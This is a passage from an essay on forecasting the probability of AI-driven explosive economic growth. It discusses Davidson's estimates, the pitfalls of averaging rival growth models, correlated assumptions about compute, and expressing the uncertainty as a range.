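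In 2021, an economist could give explosive growth a low probability mainly by doubting that the necessary AI would exist. That is harder for someone who accepts an 80% chance of a virtual worker, meaning AI that can do any remote job. If that person gives explosive growth less than 1%, they must be about 99% sure that such AI wouldn't cause it, even with decades to build robots. Bottlenecks, politics or limited demand might justify a low probability, but 99% confidence needs more evidence than economists have produced.

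The distinction between remote and physical work matters more as the arrival of capable AI looks more likely. Forecasts of AI that can do office work don't directly answer Davidson's question, because he assumes that a virtual worker would soon lead to capable robots. Someone who doubts this should lower the probability of an explosion given a virtual worker, or ask when AI will be able to do physical jobs too.

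### Averaging the models

A common way to combine rival models is to average their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to Roodman's model, the growth multiplier model and a statistical projection from data since 1900. The probabilities they give for explosive growth by 2100 are roughly 100%, 51% and 0%, so the average is about 50%.

But Davidson built the growth multiplier model as an adjustment to Roodman's model, and both use the same output series. Treating them as one approach with half the weight reduces the average to 38%. If the forecaster instead counts every model separately and adds three more projections from data since 1900, the average falls to 25%. These changes add no evidence about whether growth will explode. The weights should reflect how plausible the assumptions are, and another model with the same assumptions should add very little weight.

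The method of averaging can matter even more. Suppose someone puts 90% weight on a model that gives explosive growth a 50% probability and 10% on a normal curve that gives it a probability of 10^−140. The ordinary average is 45%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 10^−14, because the second model's log odds are extreme enough to outweigh the first's despite their smaller weight. That method would make sense only if the 10^−140 were a considered judgment, but it comes only from extending the normal curve far beyond the answers it was fitted to.

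Averaging also hides the conditions under which a model applies. Davidson says we should trust the long-run explosive models only if AI can replace human workers, because rising output no longer increases the population. Korinek agrees that such models can't predict when that AI will arrive. Roodman's median of 2043 is therefore poor evidence about the date, however much weight one gives his account of history. Davidson's calculation handles this better than a simple average because he first estimates how likely the AI is to arrive and then uses the growth models that apply in each case.

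Shared assumptions can still affect both parts of the product. Cotra's estimate draws on a study of how much computing power would match the human brain, and Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar figure to estimate the cost of AI workers. If matching the brain takes less computing power than they think, AI would arrive sooner and be cheaper to run.

For example, suppose there is an even chance that the necessary computing is cheap or expensive. If it is cheap, the chance of arrival is 80% and the chance of an explosion after arrival is also 80%. If it is expensive, both are 20%. The probability of explosive growth is

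½ × 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34%

Multiplying the two average chances, 50% and 50%, gives 25%, which is too low. The correct chance of an explosion if the AI arrives is 68%, because computing is more likely to be cheap in futures where the AI arrives. A forecaster who estimates this chance for a typical future, rather than for one where the AI has arrived, will tend to underestimate it.

### Forecasting without a track record

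Nobody can check a probability of explosive growth the way weather forecasters check theirs, by seeing whether it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. The world economy has never grown by 30% a year, and a century will produce at most one test.

Forecasters can test parts of the forecast, however, by predicting when AI will complete particular kinds of work, how quickly companies will adopt it and whether output per worker will rise in the industries that adopt it first. People who do well on these questions deserve more trust when they forecast the arrival of AI. Their record is weaker evidence about what happens after machines can do almost everything, since no such economy exists. The closest historical test is the industrial revolution, for which Roodman's model gave predictions that were too low when fitted only to earlier data.

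A range can express this uncertainty better than one number. Davidson notes that reviewers of his earlier report on AI timelines (Hájek and Strasser, and also Halpern) made criticisms including that its numbers were too precise and that it should use more than one probability measure. A forecaster can produce a range by repeating the calculation with several sets of assumptions and reporting how far the results differ.

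Davidson's inputs can be used to calculate a range for the probability of explosive growth. With the same weights, the lowest estimates from his three sources give a 33% chance of a virtual worker by 2080, and the highest give 77%. The chance of an explosion given such AI could be anywhere from one in three, his lower limit, to the 75% he would have chosen directly. Combining the low values gives a 12% chance of explosive growth, and combining the high values gives 58%, which is close to the 15–60% he says he might have chosen on a different day. The 12–58% range isn't a 90% confidence range, because he didn't choose the inputs as percentiles. An economist who gives an explosion only a 5% chance even with the necessary AI would fall well below it.
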